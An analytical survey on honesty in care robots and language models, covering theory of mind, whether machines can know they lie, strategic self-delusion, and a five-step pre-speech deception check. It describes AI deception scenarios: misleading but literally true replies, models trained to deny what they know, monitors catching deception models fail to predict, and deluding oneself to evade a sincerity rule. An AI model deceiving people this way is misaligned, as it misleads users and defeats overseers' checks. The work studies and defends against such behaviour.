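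The amount of computation is another reason to stop early. If an agent considers up to M models of the other at each of l levels, it has to solve about M^l planning problems. With ten models, two levels require 100 problems and five levels require 100,000. But stopping early also has a drawback, because no agent in this framework can model another as more sophisticated than itself. A robot that assumes Hana takes its words literally can't foresee that she will suspect a double bluff.

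Agents in this framework lie whenever they expect to gain by it, although the prospect of losing someone's trust can make honesty the better choice. The framework has no rule against lying, so an engineer would have to add one. Gmytrasiewicz illustrates the calculations with a game about a tiger behind a door and leaves a detailed study of deception for later.

*What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026) used an earlier form of this framework to model people's mistaken beliefs about the agent itself. In the study, people taught the agent significantly more informatively when it could detect signs of such mistakes and respond with feedback.

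### Noticing and correcting mistakes

Several recent systems try to estimate what people in ordinary homes believe. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (Kolb, Garg and colleagues, 2026) describes one that keeps two maps of where objects are, one for the robot's beliefs and one for its estimate of the person's. When the robot sees the person, it uses her shoulders and hips to estimate which way she is facing, and guesses what route she has taken since it last saw her. It then copies into her map whatever she would have seen on the way.

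One test used a simulated house where someone had moved most of the objects while the owner was out. As the owner walked through the rooms, the robot's estimates of where she thought things were differed from her actual beliefs by an average of 36 centimetres per object. Errors in the simulator accounted for more than a third of that difference. An error of that size wouldn't matter if the robot were estimating whether Hana thinks her medicine is upstairs or in the kitchen, but it could matter if the choice were between two adjacent drawers.

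The test was also easier for the robot because the simulated owner had perfect perception and updated her beliefs by the rule the robot assumed she used. Hana, by contrast, may look straight at the cabinet without noticing the medicine, or notice it and forget.

The system can also warn people about their mistakes. It lists the objects the person seems to be wrong about, and a language model picks out the ones she needs for what she is about to do. With the most cautious instructions, 23 per cent of the model's picks were irrelevant, and it missed 59 per cent of the relevant objects. With other instructions, it missed only 14 per cent of the relevant objects, but 44 per cent of its picks were irrelevant. Kolb and colleagues prefer the cautious version because they expect people to dislike unnecessary warnings.

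In *MindPower*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI models that interpret images and video can work out how to help. Of their 590 scenarios, 390 involve correcting a false belief. In one, Alice leaves an apple on the table, David puts it in the fridge, and Alice comes back and walks around the kitchen. The model has to infer that she is looking for the apple and thinks it is still on the table, and then plan to fetch it for her.

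The researchers trained a model on four-fifths of the scenarios and tested it on the rest. It produced 15 per cent of the correct individual actions, compared with 3 per cent for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and 26 per cent for nine trained people. The human score is probably low because the test compares each answer with one reference plan, so someone who helps Alice in a different way loses points.

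In *MindPower*, the models see the whole video before answering. A real helper has to decide when to step in as events unfold, which is the task in *MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026). Its system keeps one table of where objects are and another of where each person believes those objects are. It steps in only when a false belief prevents the person from doing something.

This system completed 14 per cent of the tasks, compared with 4 per cent for GPT-5.4, a more recent OpenAI model. Without the tables, it completed none. It stepped in at the right time in about 36 per cent of the cases where someone needed help, and almost never interrupted when nobody did. Avoiding needless interruptions is easy, though, since another model tested got a perfect score on that measure by never stepping in at all. A robot using this system would rarely annoy Hana, but it would leave most of her harmful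 mistakes uncorrected.

A robot can also try to prevent a person from forming false beliefs about it. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (Persiani and Hellström, 2025; first presented in 2022) describes a robot that chooses what to say about its plan by estimating what the listener already expects. It measures the listener's misunderstanding as −log P, where P is the probability the robot thinks the listener assigns to its actual goal and plan, so the misunderstanding is zero when P is 1. The robot picks the statements that reduce the misunderstanding most.

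In a warehouse scenario, a robot describing its plan might start with "I will grab a red circle" instead of "I will navigate to the central corridor", because any plan might involve the corridor. Ten people tried to guess the robot's goal from such statements. After hearing a fifth of the plan, usually about two statements, they guessed correctly 85 per cent of the time. When the robot described its plan from start to finish, they needed to hear almost all of it to do as well.

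The robot would never mention an action that isn't in its plan, even though it has no separate rule against lying. It models the listener as believing what it says, so a false statement would make her rule out the actual plan. P would then fall to zero, and the statement would score minus infinity. In the case of Hana's medicine, a similar measure would also count against saying "I put it in the drawer this morning", because that makes her less likely to think of the cabinet.

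This only works if the listener trusts the robot. Suppose Hana would take "It is in the drawer" as a trick and look upstairs, where the object really is. A robot that cared only about the accuracy of her beliefs would have a reason to say it. That isn't a lie under the traditional definition, because the robot doesn't want her to believe the sentence, but a sincerity filter would rightly block it.

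These systems have faced very different tests, and few have had to estimate the beliefs of people in the same room.

| System | Setting | People who took part |
|---|---|---|
| Dissing and Bolander | A real robot at a table | 50, in the room |
| Gray and Breazeal | Videos of a real robot | 113, online |
| Callaghan and colleagues | A teaching task | Yes, in person |
| Kolb and colleagues | A simulated house; they also ran the system on a real robot, but give no figures | None in the measured tests |
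| Zhang and colleagues, *MindPower* | Videos of simulated homes | Nine, for comparison with the models |
| Zhang and colleagues, *MindHelper* | Live simulated homes | None as users |
| Persiani and Hellström | Pictures and text on a screen | 10 |

Another approach is to wait for the person to reveal what she believes. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, built this into a wheelchair-mounted robot arm and tested it on the real arm and a digital copy. If the user asks why the arm can't pick up the greenish cup, the system infers that she thinks it can see one. It checks its records and explains that it doesn't see one. She can also correct the robot. If it says the microwave is closed, she can reply that it is open, and the robot changes its record. Most of the other systems assume the person is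 wrong when she and the robot disagree.

### Do robots need to read minds?

In *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics*, Jung (2026) argues that robots will make only limited social progress by inferring mental states. He thinks this approach rests on three mistaken assumptions: that behaviour gets its meaning from the hidden states that cause it, that we understand people only by inferring those states, and that a passive observer has all the information needed to infer them. The false-belief task fits these assumptions well, because the child watches Sally but never interacts with her.

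Jung's alternative view is that people create meaning together as they respond to each other. Someone says "thank you" because the situation calls for it, whether or not she feels grateful. A raised hand might be a greeting, but neither person can be sure until the other responds. A robot should therefore treat its actions partly as experiments, watch how people react and repair any misunderstanding.

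Jung still sees a place for theory of mind, but he points out that language models give sensible replies by predicting what comes next, and that self-driving cars can negotiate traffic by modelling how drivers affect one another. The language model example is weak, because a system that predicts words may still represent people's beliefs.

His view is more convincing about greetings than about Hana's medicine, because she has a belief about where the medicine is before the robot speaks, and that belief will determine where she goes. But his advice is useful even to engineers who want to estimate her beliefs. A robot that is unsure whether she saw it move the medicine can ask, "Do you know where I put it?", and her answer will probably tell it more than the angle of her shoulders.

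Nobody appears to have replied to Jung directly. *Humanoid Factors* (2026), a set of design principles for humanoid robots, argues, by contrast, that these robots need to infer people's beliefs, and that the inferences must be accurate and well calibrated. *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) cites studies in which people found robots that reason about beliefs more helpful, socially competent and trustworthy. It also notes that robots' explanations don't always improve people's understanding, so high ratings alone don't show that a robot has understood its user or made itself understood.

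Elmadagli and Renoux (2026) go further than Jung and argue that social robotics should abandon the concept of theory of mind, partly because they consider it neuronormative, meaning it treats one kind of mind as the standard for everyone. Engineers could take this criticism seriously and still model beliefs. A robot that assumes everyone notices and remembers the same things will make more mistakes about people whose attention or memory differs, including many who need care.

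### When the robot is wrong about Hana

Suppose the robot thinks Hana saw it move her medicine to the cabinet, but she was asleep. She asks where the medicine is, and it says, "Where I put it." The robot means the cabinet and expects her to understand that, but she goes to the drawer.

The robot hasn't lied or broken the rule against trying to give people false beliefs, because it believed what it said and wanted Hana to form a true belief. It also hasn't broken the stricter rules against knowingly causing false beliefs and failing to correct the ones it notices, because it wasn't aware of any. But Hana was still misled, which these rules are meant to prevent. A robot with a poor listener model can follow all of them and still mislead people often.

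Better cameras and models would reduce these mistakes, but the robot can also allow for them. Suppose leaving Hana with a false belief would do k times as much harm as telling her something she already knows. The robot should then tell her whenever its credence that she is mistaken exceeds 1/(k + 1). For her slippers, k might be 1, so the robot should speak only if she is more likely than not to be wrong. For her medicine, k might be 19, which lowers the threshold to 0.05. Even if the robot is 90 per cent sure that she saw it go upstairs with the box, it should tell her where the medicine is.

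## Whether a machine can know that it is not lying

A robot can be wrong about itself as well as about Hana. Suppose it tells her that her medicine is upstairs, and she asks, "Are you lying to me?" To answer "No" sincerely, the robot needs a belief about its own beliefs. To know that it isn't lying, it also needs that belief to be correct, and not just by luck.

### Having a belief and knowing about it

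Suppose the robot's navigation system has recorded that the medicine is upstairs, and the robot drives there for every dose. By McCarthy's standard, the robot believes that the medicine is upstairs. It has access to this belief if the systems that plan its speech can also use the record. It believes that it has this belief only if it represents something like "I believe the medicine is upstairs", which is a claim about the robot rather than the medicine.

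The robot has a belief but no access to it if its speech system never receives the record. If the system does receive it, the robot can tell her where her medicine is without representing itself. A robot can also be mistaken about what it believes. For example, if it keeps a list of its beliefs for its engineers to read, the list might be a day out of date.

Logicians describe perfect self-knowledge of belief with two principles, in which Bp means "the robot believes that p" and ¬ means "not":

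- Positive introspection, Bp → BBp: what I believe, I believe that I believe.
- Negative introspection, ¬Bp → B¬Bp: what I do not believe, I believe that I do not believe.

Sakama and colleagues used principles like these, for intention and communication as well as belief, to prove that a liar always believes it is lying. A robot needs less than that to know that a sincere statement isn't a lie. If it believes p, "the medicine is upstairs", and says so, positive introspection gives it the belief that it believes p. A lie would require it to believe ¬p, so if it is also right in thinking that its beliefs about the medicine don't contradict each other, it can conclude that it isn't lying. A robot that guesses, saying p while believing neither p nor ¬p, needs negative introspection to recognize that it doesn't believe ¬p.

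A robot with a belief base can easily satisfy both principles. To find out whether it believes that the medicine is upstairs, it checks the base for that entry. It can then report that it has the belief if the entry is there, and that it doesn't if the entry is missing. It needn't store an endless series of beliefs about beliefs, because it can check the base whenever a question arises. This works only if the base guides what the robot does.

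Negative introspection becomes harder if the robot's beliefs include everything that follows from its entries. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that, in a logic with "all" and "some", no program can always determine whether one sentence follows from others. A program can search for a proof and will eventually find one if it exists, but if there is none, the search may never end. The robot could therefore confirm many of its beliefs but might never establish that it lacks a particular one. Engineers can avoid this by counting as beliefs only what the robot can derive within a fixed time, such as one second.

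If a language model believes anything, the belief depends on patterns across very many numerical weights, not on a list the model can consult. Nothing in its design guarantees that the sentence "I believe the medicine is upstairs" comes from the same patterns as the rest of its behaviour. It has also learned from human writing how people talk about their beliefs, so it could describe itself fluently but incorrectly. Both principles might still roughly hold for it, but engineers would have to test whether they do.

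### Early arguments about lying machines

Philosophers asked what machines could know about themselves well before anyone could test it. Michael Scriven's essay "The Compleat Robot" appeared in the collection *Dimensions of Mind*, which Frederick Schick reviewed in *The Thinking Machines* in February 1961. By Schick's account, Scriven held that a supercomputer would eventually do better than people at whatever they can do. He argued this by describing computations whose counterparts in language we would accept as signs of observing, learning and so on. In the same collection, Hilary Putnam argued that the traditional problems about the mind arise just as much for computing machines that describe themselves, and so have nothing to do with what is unique in human experience.

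Schick also mentions that someone can resist such conclusions by redescribing what the machine does. They can deny that it answers questions and maintain that it only records them, performs operations and provides answers.

Lying was a topic in this debate by 1961, when Daya Krishna published a four-page note called *‘Lying’ and the Compleat Robot*. In 1976 John Morris asked directly whether computers could ever lie, and concluded that they could. Paulo Castro sets out Morris's reasoning in *Lying, computers and self-awareness* before rejecting it. Morris thought that a liar must assert something, believe something that contradicts it, and want the listener to believe the words. He then looked for each of these in a computer:

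- Whether a printout is an assertion depends on how a reader interprets it in its context.
- A computer can want something in the sense that its programmer has built a bias into its behaviour.
- A computer always believes what it asserts, because it strictly follows its program, but it can imitate a liar by misreporting what it "intends" to do.

Castro considers the first two criteria too weak, with some reason, since a reader can find an assertion in a printed chart and a thermostat has a bias towards a warm room. Morris's point about belief is weaker still, because following a program isn't the same as believing its output. If a robot's program makes it say that the medicine is in the drawer and then drive to the upstairs cabinet, the robot has followed its program both times, but it can hardly believe that the medicine is in both places.

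### Castro's argument that a computer cannot lie

Castro wants a test for lying that doesn't depend on a human interpreter, so he uses a second machine to judge the first. Both are Turing machines, which read and write symbols one at a time on a long tape. Fixed rules determine each step based on the current symbol and the machine's internal state.

The judge receives a record of what the first machine read and wrote and how it moved along the tape. It searches its own rules for a starting state that would explain the record. Suppose the first machine reads 0, writes 1 and moves right. According to the judge's rules, only a machine that started in state A would replace 0 with 1, and only one that started in state B would then move right. Since the first machine can't have started in both states, the judge declares that it has lied.

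Castro's argument then runs as follows:

1. A liar knows that it is lying while it lies.
2. A machine has lied if a judge, using its own rules, can find no single starting state that explains what the machine did. The judge's rules count as the true ones.
3. For a machine to know that it is lying, it would have to apply this test to itself.
4. A machine that tests itself finds the very rules it has just used, and these always point to a single starting state.
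5. So a machine can never conclude that it is lying.
6. So a Turing machine cannot lie, and neither can a computer insofar as it is one.

Castro extends the conclusion to neural networks, the kind of system behind language models, because networks whose weights are rational numbers can compute only what a Turing machine can.

The first premise is plausible for most lies, and it fits the traditional definition, on which nobody lies by accident. The second premise is the problem. As Castro admits, the same test would detect a mere disagreement between two machines. If the nurse's robot and Hana's robot sincerely follow different rules for labelling cupboards, each will judge the other to be lying. The test includes neither belief nor an intention to be believed, and its verdict on which robot is lying depends on who is chosen as the judge.

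The third premise fails for a related reason. People know they are lying by comparing their words with what they take to be true, not by checking whether they have departed from their usual way of doing things, which a practised liar may not have done. A robot can make the same comparison. It looks up where the medicine is, finds "upstairs", detects that its planned sentence puts the medicine in the drawer and that its plan requires Hana to believe the sentence, and records "this would be a lie". An ordinary computer can carry out all these steps and store the result while it says the sentence aloud.

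Even on Castro's own test, the fourth premise assumes that a machine has only one set of rules to consult. Turing showed in 1936 that one machine can imitate any other, given a description of it. One machine could therefore contain both the liar's rules and the judge's. It could speak by the liar's rules, check itself against the judge's, and report a lie. Castro could reply that the machine's full set of rules includes those it speaks by, so a complete search would still find them. But the machine doesn't have to search all its rules, just as a person checking her honesty doesn't count her plan to deceive as evidence that what she says is true.

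A machine can also have a complete description of itself. In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved that for any procedure a computer can apply to a program's text, there is a program that applies that procedure to its own text. So if engineers can write a program that inspects a robot's code for some feature, they can build a robot that inspects its own code for that feature.

No program can predict correctly, for every possible robot, whether that robot will ever lie. If one could, an engineer could build a robot that runs the program on itself, lies if the program predicts it never will, and otherwise always tells the truth. The prediction would be wrong either way. This doesn't stop a robot from recognising that a particular sentence is a lie, and engineers can still prove that a robot with a simple enough design will never say anything that contradicts its records.

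Castro argues that an agent is morally responsible for a lie only if it knows that it is lying, and that this knowledge requires self-awareness. He adds that perhaps only the self-aware being can tell that it is self-aware, so people might fail to recognise a sentient robot. Dennett (1996), in *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, also ties responsibility to beliefs about one's own beliefs, but he describes these as something an engineer might need for practical reasons. If the chess computer Deep Blue had to manage many more tasks, including moving around, it would need an extra layer of control to watch for its own inefficient habits, oversights and dead ends. The objections to Castro's argument show that a computer can have and use the information that it is lying, but not that it can know this in the sense of consciously feeling it.

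### A robot that hears itself speak

*Real Robots that Pass Human Tests of Self-Consciousness* (2015), by Bringsjord, Licato and colleagues, describes a robot that works out a fact about itself from its own voice. The test uses a puzzle by the philosopher Luciano Floridi. Three of five pills do nothing, and the other two make a robot unable to speak. Three robots each take one pill without knowing which kind it is, and two of them get the silencing pills. A tester then asks each robot which pill it took, and accepts an answer only if the robot can prove it.

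For the physical version, the researchers used three small humanoid robots called Naos. They tapped sensors on the robots' heads instead of giving them pills, and had secretly muted two of them. When the tester asked the question, each robot tried to prove that it had not taken a silencing pill. All three failed, and all three tried to say "I don't know." Only one made a sound. It heard itself, added this to its store of knowledge, and tried again with a short argument:

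1. A robot that has taken a silencing pill cannot speak afterwards.
2. I have just spoken.
3. So I did not take a silencing pill.

It then apologised and said that it now knew the answer. It had given its first answer sincerely, but doing so made that answer out of date.

The second step is harder than it looks, because the robot must recognise the voice as its own and not that of another robot with the same voice. It also needs a first-person belief. Otherwise, Hana's robot could believe that the robot with serial number 7 has a faulty camera, not realise that it is number 7, and keep trusting its own camera. The logic that Bringsjord and colleagues use distinguishes beliefs about "I" from beliefs about a named robot, so a robot cannot automatically derive the second from the first. In earlier work, two of them had simulated a robot that applied this kind of reasoning to a mirror. It concluded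 that it was seeing its reflection after another robot twice made the same movements as it did at the same moment. It then saw a red mark on the reflection's head and wiped its own head.

The robots had a lot of help with the pill puzzle. The researchers supplied the rule about silencing pills in advance and chose a form of inference that suited this example. In an earlier, simulated version, the robot also couldn't hear. After it displayed "I don't know", the system gave it the knowledge that it had said so, and a person had to type the question again. Bringsjord doesn't believe that any of these robots is self-conscious. He thinks real self-consciousness requires conscious experience, which he considers impossible for a mere machine, though he allows that some of his co-authors may disagree. The researchers set out to build the logical structure of self-consciousness.

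The more important limit for honesty is that the robot learned about a pill, not about a belief or an intention. It could extend the method to beliefs. If it noticed itself driving to the upstairs cabinet at noon, it could infer, much as an observer would, that it believed the medicine was there. But if it detects its lies by listening to itself, it will detect them only after Hana has heard them. It could still apologise and correct itself, which a robot without such self-knowledge could not do.

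### How accurately language models report on themselves

A language model could report its beliefs without looking inward. Asked "Do you believe the medicine is upstairs?", it can consider where the medicine is and, if the answer is "upstairs", reply "Yes, I do." Philosophers call this the transparency of belief, and people seem to do it all the time. Smolin and Wilder's experiments suggest that capable models have the access this requires, because the probabilities they state predict their bets and other decisions well. A model that can state such a probability can report its own credence just by adding "I think".

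The method is less reliable for finding out what a model believed a moment ago. Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's answer can depend heavily on the line of reasoning it follows. A model that considers the question again may therefore report a new belief instead of the one behind its earlier statement. And the method can't reveal an intention, because a robot won't learn why it told Hana "It is in the drawer" by thinking about the drawer.

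Evidence about whether models know that they have lied is more mixed. Ren and colleagues found in 2025 that GPT-4o's later answers about whether it had lied matched the researchers' classification 84 per cent of the time. Suppose a robot were equally accurate about its lies and its honest answers, and that one in ten of its answers was a lie. If it then said "I didn't lie", the chance that it had lied would fall from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent. If it said "I lied", it would be right only about 37 per cent of the time, because it gives nine honest answers for every lie. Hana could be somewhat reassured by a denial, but she should not assume that a confession is true.

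However, this kind of agreement doesn't prove self-knowledge, because GPT-4o could have judged its earlier answer as anyone else would, by comparing it with the facts. To show that a model has special knowledge of itself, researchers would have to find that it judges its own answers better than an equally capable model judges them with the same evidence.

Models seem to do worse at predicting their own deception. In the experiments reported in *Confidently Deceptive*, when a monitor flagged a model's answer, the model had usually failed to predict that answer. The models may have known their usual habits well and been wrong only about how they behave under pressure, but it is under pressure that a robot most needs to know whether it is about to lie.

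A false self-report can also come from a model that has the right information, like the one Cooney and colleagues trained to deny knowing its user's gender. An experimenter who saw only the denial might conclude that the model lacked access to its own belief. So researchers can use self-reports to measure self-knowledge only if the model has no reason to lie about itself, such as having been trained to conceal something.

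### Changing a belief to suit a statement

Even a robot with perfect self-knowledge could get round a rule against lying. If it may say only what it believes, and it would gain by saying something false, it can try to believe the falsehood first. *Truthful AI* calls this strategic delusion and describes three ways it could arise. Training might produce it unintentionally by rewarding a system both for sincerity and for false statements. A developer might produce it deliberately and use the system where its delusions mislead customers but do little harm to its performance. Or a system might change its own beliefs whenever it wanted to say something false.

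Suppose the care robot earns 3 points if Hana stays off the stairs and 1 point for a correct answer that sends her up them, and that these are its only choices. Believing that the medicine is in the drawer lowers its score by c points on average, because it might act on the mistake. Delusion then scores higher than the correct answer if 3 − c is more than 1, which means c is less than 2. If the delusion lasts ten minutes, the chance of an emergency in that time is one in a thousand, and going to the wrong place would lose the robot 100 points, then c is only 0.1. A shorter delusion makes c even smaller, so its expected value is higher by the robot's own scoring.

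A robot with a belief base can't delude itself just by editing a file. Suppose it changes the medicine's recorded location from "upstairs" to "drawer", tells Hana the medicine is in the drawer, and then restores the old entry from a backup. If it would still have driven to the upstairs cabinet in an emergency while the entry was changed, it believed all along that the medicine was upstairs, and its answer was a lie. It was deluded only if it would have rushed to the drawer.

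Nejati-Mehr and colleagues imagine a detective, Snooper Cooper, who wants secret information from a flat-earth society. The society tests new members with a very accurate lie detector, and Cooper is bad at lying and misleading anyway. So just before the meeting he takes a pill that makes him temporarily believe that the earth is flat. He assures the members that it obviously is, passes the test and learns their secret. As he leaves, his old beliefs return, and he remembers everything he heard.

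On the traditional definition, Cooper doesn't lie, because he believes what he says when he says it. He could even know that he isn't lying. If a member asked him whether he believed the earth was flat, he would correctly say yes. Both introspection principles could hold for him throughout the meeting, and he still wouldn't know that he was taking part in a deception.

Nejati-Mehr and colleagues think that whether Cooper's statement is honest depends on how we describe it. They borrow Elizabeth Anscombe's idea that an action can have several descriptions and is intentional only under those the agent could give in answer to the question "Why are you doing that?" At the meeting, Cooper could not answer "To deceive the society." Taken alone, his remark is honest in the sense that it contributes cooperatively to the conversation. But it is also a step in a plan he made before taking the pill,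 and once the pill wears off he can truthfully say that he deceived the society. The remark is dishonest as part of that longer action, and Cooper didn't have to be aware of his aim at every moment for this to be so.

Cooper's remark is a means to deception, like the help given by Melanie, the swindler who is helpful only to win her victim's trust. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues contrast Melanie with someone who answers a murderer's questions honestly because she can't lie convincingly, but who also intends to run away. Her honest answers are not a means of escape, so her plan to flee doesn't make them dishonest.

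This verdict on Cooper is right, since otherwise anyone with a supply of pills could swindle people and still count as honest. It implies that to establish its honesty, a robot must know both what it believes when it speaks and how it came to believe it, in particular whether it changed its mind because of evidence or because the new belief would be useful to express.

An honest agent, in Nejati-Mehr and colleagues' sense, would never begin a plan like Cooper's. This account covers a robot that edits its own beliefs. It also works fairly well when a developer does the editing, although the dishonesty is then the developer's. The developer is in Cooper's position before he takes the pill, while the robot is only ever in his position at the meeting.

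A robot's delusions can also arise by accident in training. Suppose engineers reward a robot for sincerity and also for keeping Hana off the stairs, and the robot gradually comes to believe that her medicine is never upstairs. Nobody planned this, so the robot's answer isn't part of a dishonest plan. The robot is sincere, it reports its own beliefs accurately, and it has no earlier change of mind to remember. A regulator applying the standard in *Truthful AI* could still call the answer a negligent falsehood if the robot's own camera had recorded the medicine going into the cabinet.

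## A check the robot could run before it speaks

A robot that can look up its own beliefs and aims can consult them before it answers Hana. The attitudes it needs fit together into a check with five steps:

1. Work out what the sentence says, and what Hana will take it to imply.
2. Compare both with the robot's beliefs. Reject the sentence if the robot would be saying in earnest something it believes is false.
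3. Predict how the sentence will change Hana's beliefs. If it won't lead her towards anything the robot believes is false, the robot may say it.
4. If it will, find out whether the robot's reason for choosing the sentence depends on that false belief.
5. Say the sentence, rephrase it, add a correction or stay silent.

Step 2 is the sincerity filter with an exemption for jokes and stories. Step 4 makes the check more lenient, because a robot that stopped after step 3 would have to reject every sentence it expected to mislead Hana, even as a side effect. If the robot finds at step 4 that it is trying to produce a false belief, it should give up that way of getting what it wants. If the false belief would only be a side effect, the robot can keep the sentence and add a correction.

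### The four replies

Hana asks whether her medicine is in the kitchen drawer. The robot carried it to a cabinet upstairs and wants her to stay off the stairs. The numbers here are invented. The robot's credence that the medicine is in the drawer is 0.02, and Hana's is 0.5. Her chance of climbing the stairs is 0.05 if the robot offers to fetch the medicine, and otherwise equals her credence that it is upstairs. The robot gains 10 points if she stays off the stairs and loses 2 if it goes to the cabinet.

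| Reply | Hana's credence in "drawer" afterwards | Chance she climbs | Robot's average score | Score with her credence held at 0.5 | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) "It is in the drawer." | 0.97 | 0.03 | 9.7 | 5 | Reject as a lie |
| (b) "I put it in the drawer this morning." | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9 | 5 | Reject as an attempt to mislead |
| (c) "It is upstairs, let me fetch it." | 0.03 | 0.05 | 7.5 | 7.5 | Say it |
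| (d) Silence | 0.50 | 0.50 | 5 | 5 | Allow it |

Reply (a) fails at step 2. Reply (b) passes that step because the robot did put the medicine in the drawer this morning, but at step 1 the robot also identified the implied claim that the medicine is still there. At step 3, the robot predicts that (b) will raise Hana's credence in that claim from 0.5 to 0.9, further from the robot's own. Her chance of climbing falls from 0.5 to 0.1, so (b) scores 4 points more than silence.

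In step 4, the robot repeats the prediction with Hana's credence held at 0.5. Her chance of climbing then stays at 0.5, so (b) scores no higher than silence. The whole advantage of (b) came from the false belief, so the robot intends that belief.

Ward and colleagues' test for intention works the other way round. It would hold Hana's credence at 0.9 and check whether another reply would then score as well. Silence would, since it too would score 9. The two versions agree whenever the value of Hana's belief to the robot doesn't depend on which words produced it.

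The robot has to compare (b) with every other reply, because comparing it only with silence can miss a lie. Suppose Hana dislikes being ignored, so any answer earns one extra point. With her credence held at 0.5, (b) now scores 6 and silence scores 5, so (b) seems worth saying even if it doesn't change her belief. But (c) scores 8.5, and (b) beats it only if Hana comes to believe that the medicine is in the drawer, which raises the score of (b) to 10.

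In the original example, a robot with no check would choose (a), and a robot with only a sincerity filter would choose (b). The full check leads to (c), which scores 1.5 points less than (b). If the robot instead reworded (b) as "I put it in the drawer this morning, but I've moved it upstairs since", Hana would probably go upstairs, and the robot would score only about 0.3. So a robot that could only reword its sentences would say nothing. To find (c), it has to look for an honest way to achieve the same aim.

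Silence passes the check because it doesn't change Hana's credence. If she were already sure the medicine was in the drawer, the robot would need a separate rule requiring it to speak up to correct false beliefs.

### When the robot misjudges Hana

Suppose the robot wrongly thinks that Hana watched it carry the medicine upstairs. It predicts that (b) will hardly change her belief about where the medicine is, so the reply passes the check, and the robot might say it just to tell her about its morning. Hana then goes to the drawer to look for the medicine.

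Suppose the robot thinks she was asleep when she was watching. Reply (b) wouldn't fool her, but the check still rejects it because the robot would be saying it to fool her.

If the robot's model of its listener is faulty, the check can therefore miss an accidental deception, but not a planned one, because the plan relies on the same faulty predictions. This holds only if the robot uses one model of Hana both to plan its words and to check them. If a language model chose (b) because such answers tend to keep people in their chairs, and a separate program ran the check with its own estimate of what Hana knows, the check could miss the plan.

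The robot should also examine each possibility separately rather than average over its uncertainty. Suppose it is 90 per cent sure that she saw the move, in which case (b) would leave her credence at 0.05. If she didn't see it, (b) would raise her credence from 0.5 to 0.9. The average rise is only 0.04, even though there is a one-in-ten chance that (b) will badly mislead her about her medicine.

*Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* makes a similar point about ethical machines in general. Even a perfect ethical reasoner could produce unethical behaviour if the robot's perception gave it the wrong facts.

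### Sincerity as a message format

Engineers wrote a version of step 2 into a standard long ago. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, or FIPA (2002), published a library of messages that software agents can send one another. One of them, "inform", has a precondition and an intended effect. For a robot r telling Hana h that p, they are:

- Precondition: Bᵣp ∧ ¬Bᵣ(Bifₕp ∨ Uifₕp)
- Intended effect: Bₕp

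The robot must believe p, and it must not think that Hana already believes p or its opposite (Bif) or leans towards either (Uif). It intends her to come to believe p. The receiver of an inform message may conclude that the sender believes p and wants the receiver to believe it too. Whether the receiver does believe it depends on how much she trusts the sender.

FIPA has other messages for listeners who do have a view. An agent uses "confirm" when it thinks the listener is uncertain about something true, and "disconfirm" when it thinks the listener believes, or is inclined to believe, something false. FIPA's example is an agent correcting another that seems to think a shark is a mammal. So the standard already requires an agent to have some beliefs about the listener's beliefs, though only to choose the right kind of message.

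An agent that followed the standard would not send reply (a) as an inform message, but it could send (b), because the precondition covers only what the message states. That may matter little between programs that exchange formal statements and infer nothing further from them, but Hana infers more from what people tell her than their words state.

FIPA acknowledges in a footnote that an agent might not want to be sincere, for example to protect confidential information, but excludes such cases from its standard. An agent that is unwilling to tell another whether something is true can still be honest by sending a "refuse" message, which the standard provides.

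The standard can't make an agent sincere, because nobody outside the agent can verify what it believes. Icard, Bourgne and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts*, repeat this criticism and relax the precondition so that their agents can lie. They then classify each statement by whether the speaker believes it and whether it is true:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
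| The speaker believes it | Objective truth | Erroneous truth |
| The speaker doesn't believe it | Erroneous lie | Objective lie |

Reply (a) is an objective lie, while (b) and (c) are objective truths. The framework can't distinguish a helpful answer from a misleading one on honesty, because it doesn't represent intentions to deceive or beliefs about beliefs. It also treats anything missing from the speaker's beliefs as something the speaker believes is false, so it counts a guess as a lie.

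The framework adds a model of consequences. Its rules specify what will happen if a listener finds a statement credible, and the program then judges the speaker's options under several moral theories. An engineer could add a rule that Hana will look in the drawer if she hears (b). The program could then count the wasted trip against (b), but it would still classify the reply as honest. Icard and colleagues say that representing deception as an intended change of belief would require something like the dynamic epistemic logics of lying.

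### Training with a deception check

Sahbane and colleagues come closer to step 4. Their program for detecting deception in small games checks for intention as well as false belief. They used it to compare two ways of training a player not to deceive.

One method, called path-specific objectives, trains the player as if its actions had no effect on what its opponent decides. In the war game, a weak signaller can pretend to be strong. This method trains the signaller only to do what suits its type, so it learns to defend when strong and retreat when weak.

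The other method, shielding, starts with a policy known to be safe. Whenever training produces a policy that would score better, the program checks it for deception in every possible situation and adopts it only if it passes.

A second game shows the difference between the methods. The signaller sees a number (0, 1 or 2) and sends a signal. The opponent, who sees only the signal, bets on the number. The signaller scores when the bet is right, but one time in ten it would score more if the opponent bet on the next number up (or on 0, if the number was 2). Because this is rare, the opponent still does best by trusting the signal.

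| Training | War game | Number game |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | Deceives, with the best possible score | Deceives, with the best possible score |
| Path-specific objectives | Honest, with the best honest score | Doesn't deceive, but learns nothing |
| Shielding | Honest, with the best honest score | Honest, with the best honest score |

In the number game, the signaller can score only by influencing the opponent, so if training doesn't count that influence, every policy gets the same score. A care robot trained this way would have no reason to mislead Hana about her medicine or to tell her where it is. This is a serious objection to using the method for any robot whose job is to inform people.

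Shielding suits such a robot better, but these results are a proof of concept. Each game lasts one turn, the opponent's policy never changes, and there are few enough situations for the program to examine them all. In larger problems, Sahbane and colleagues suggest checking a random sample of situations, which would let some deceptions through. The method also needs a safe policy to start from, and they don't know how reliably it finds good policies.

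The shield works during training, so the finished robot could be honest merely out of habit. To reject (b) knowingly, it would have to run the check itself when Hana asks her question.

### How much computing the check needs

Checking four replies is easy, because the robot updates its model of Hana once for each. The work grows quickly when the robot plans a whole conversation. With 20 possible remarks at each of five turns, it must consider 20⁵, or 3.2 million, sequences.

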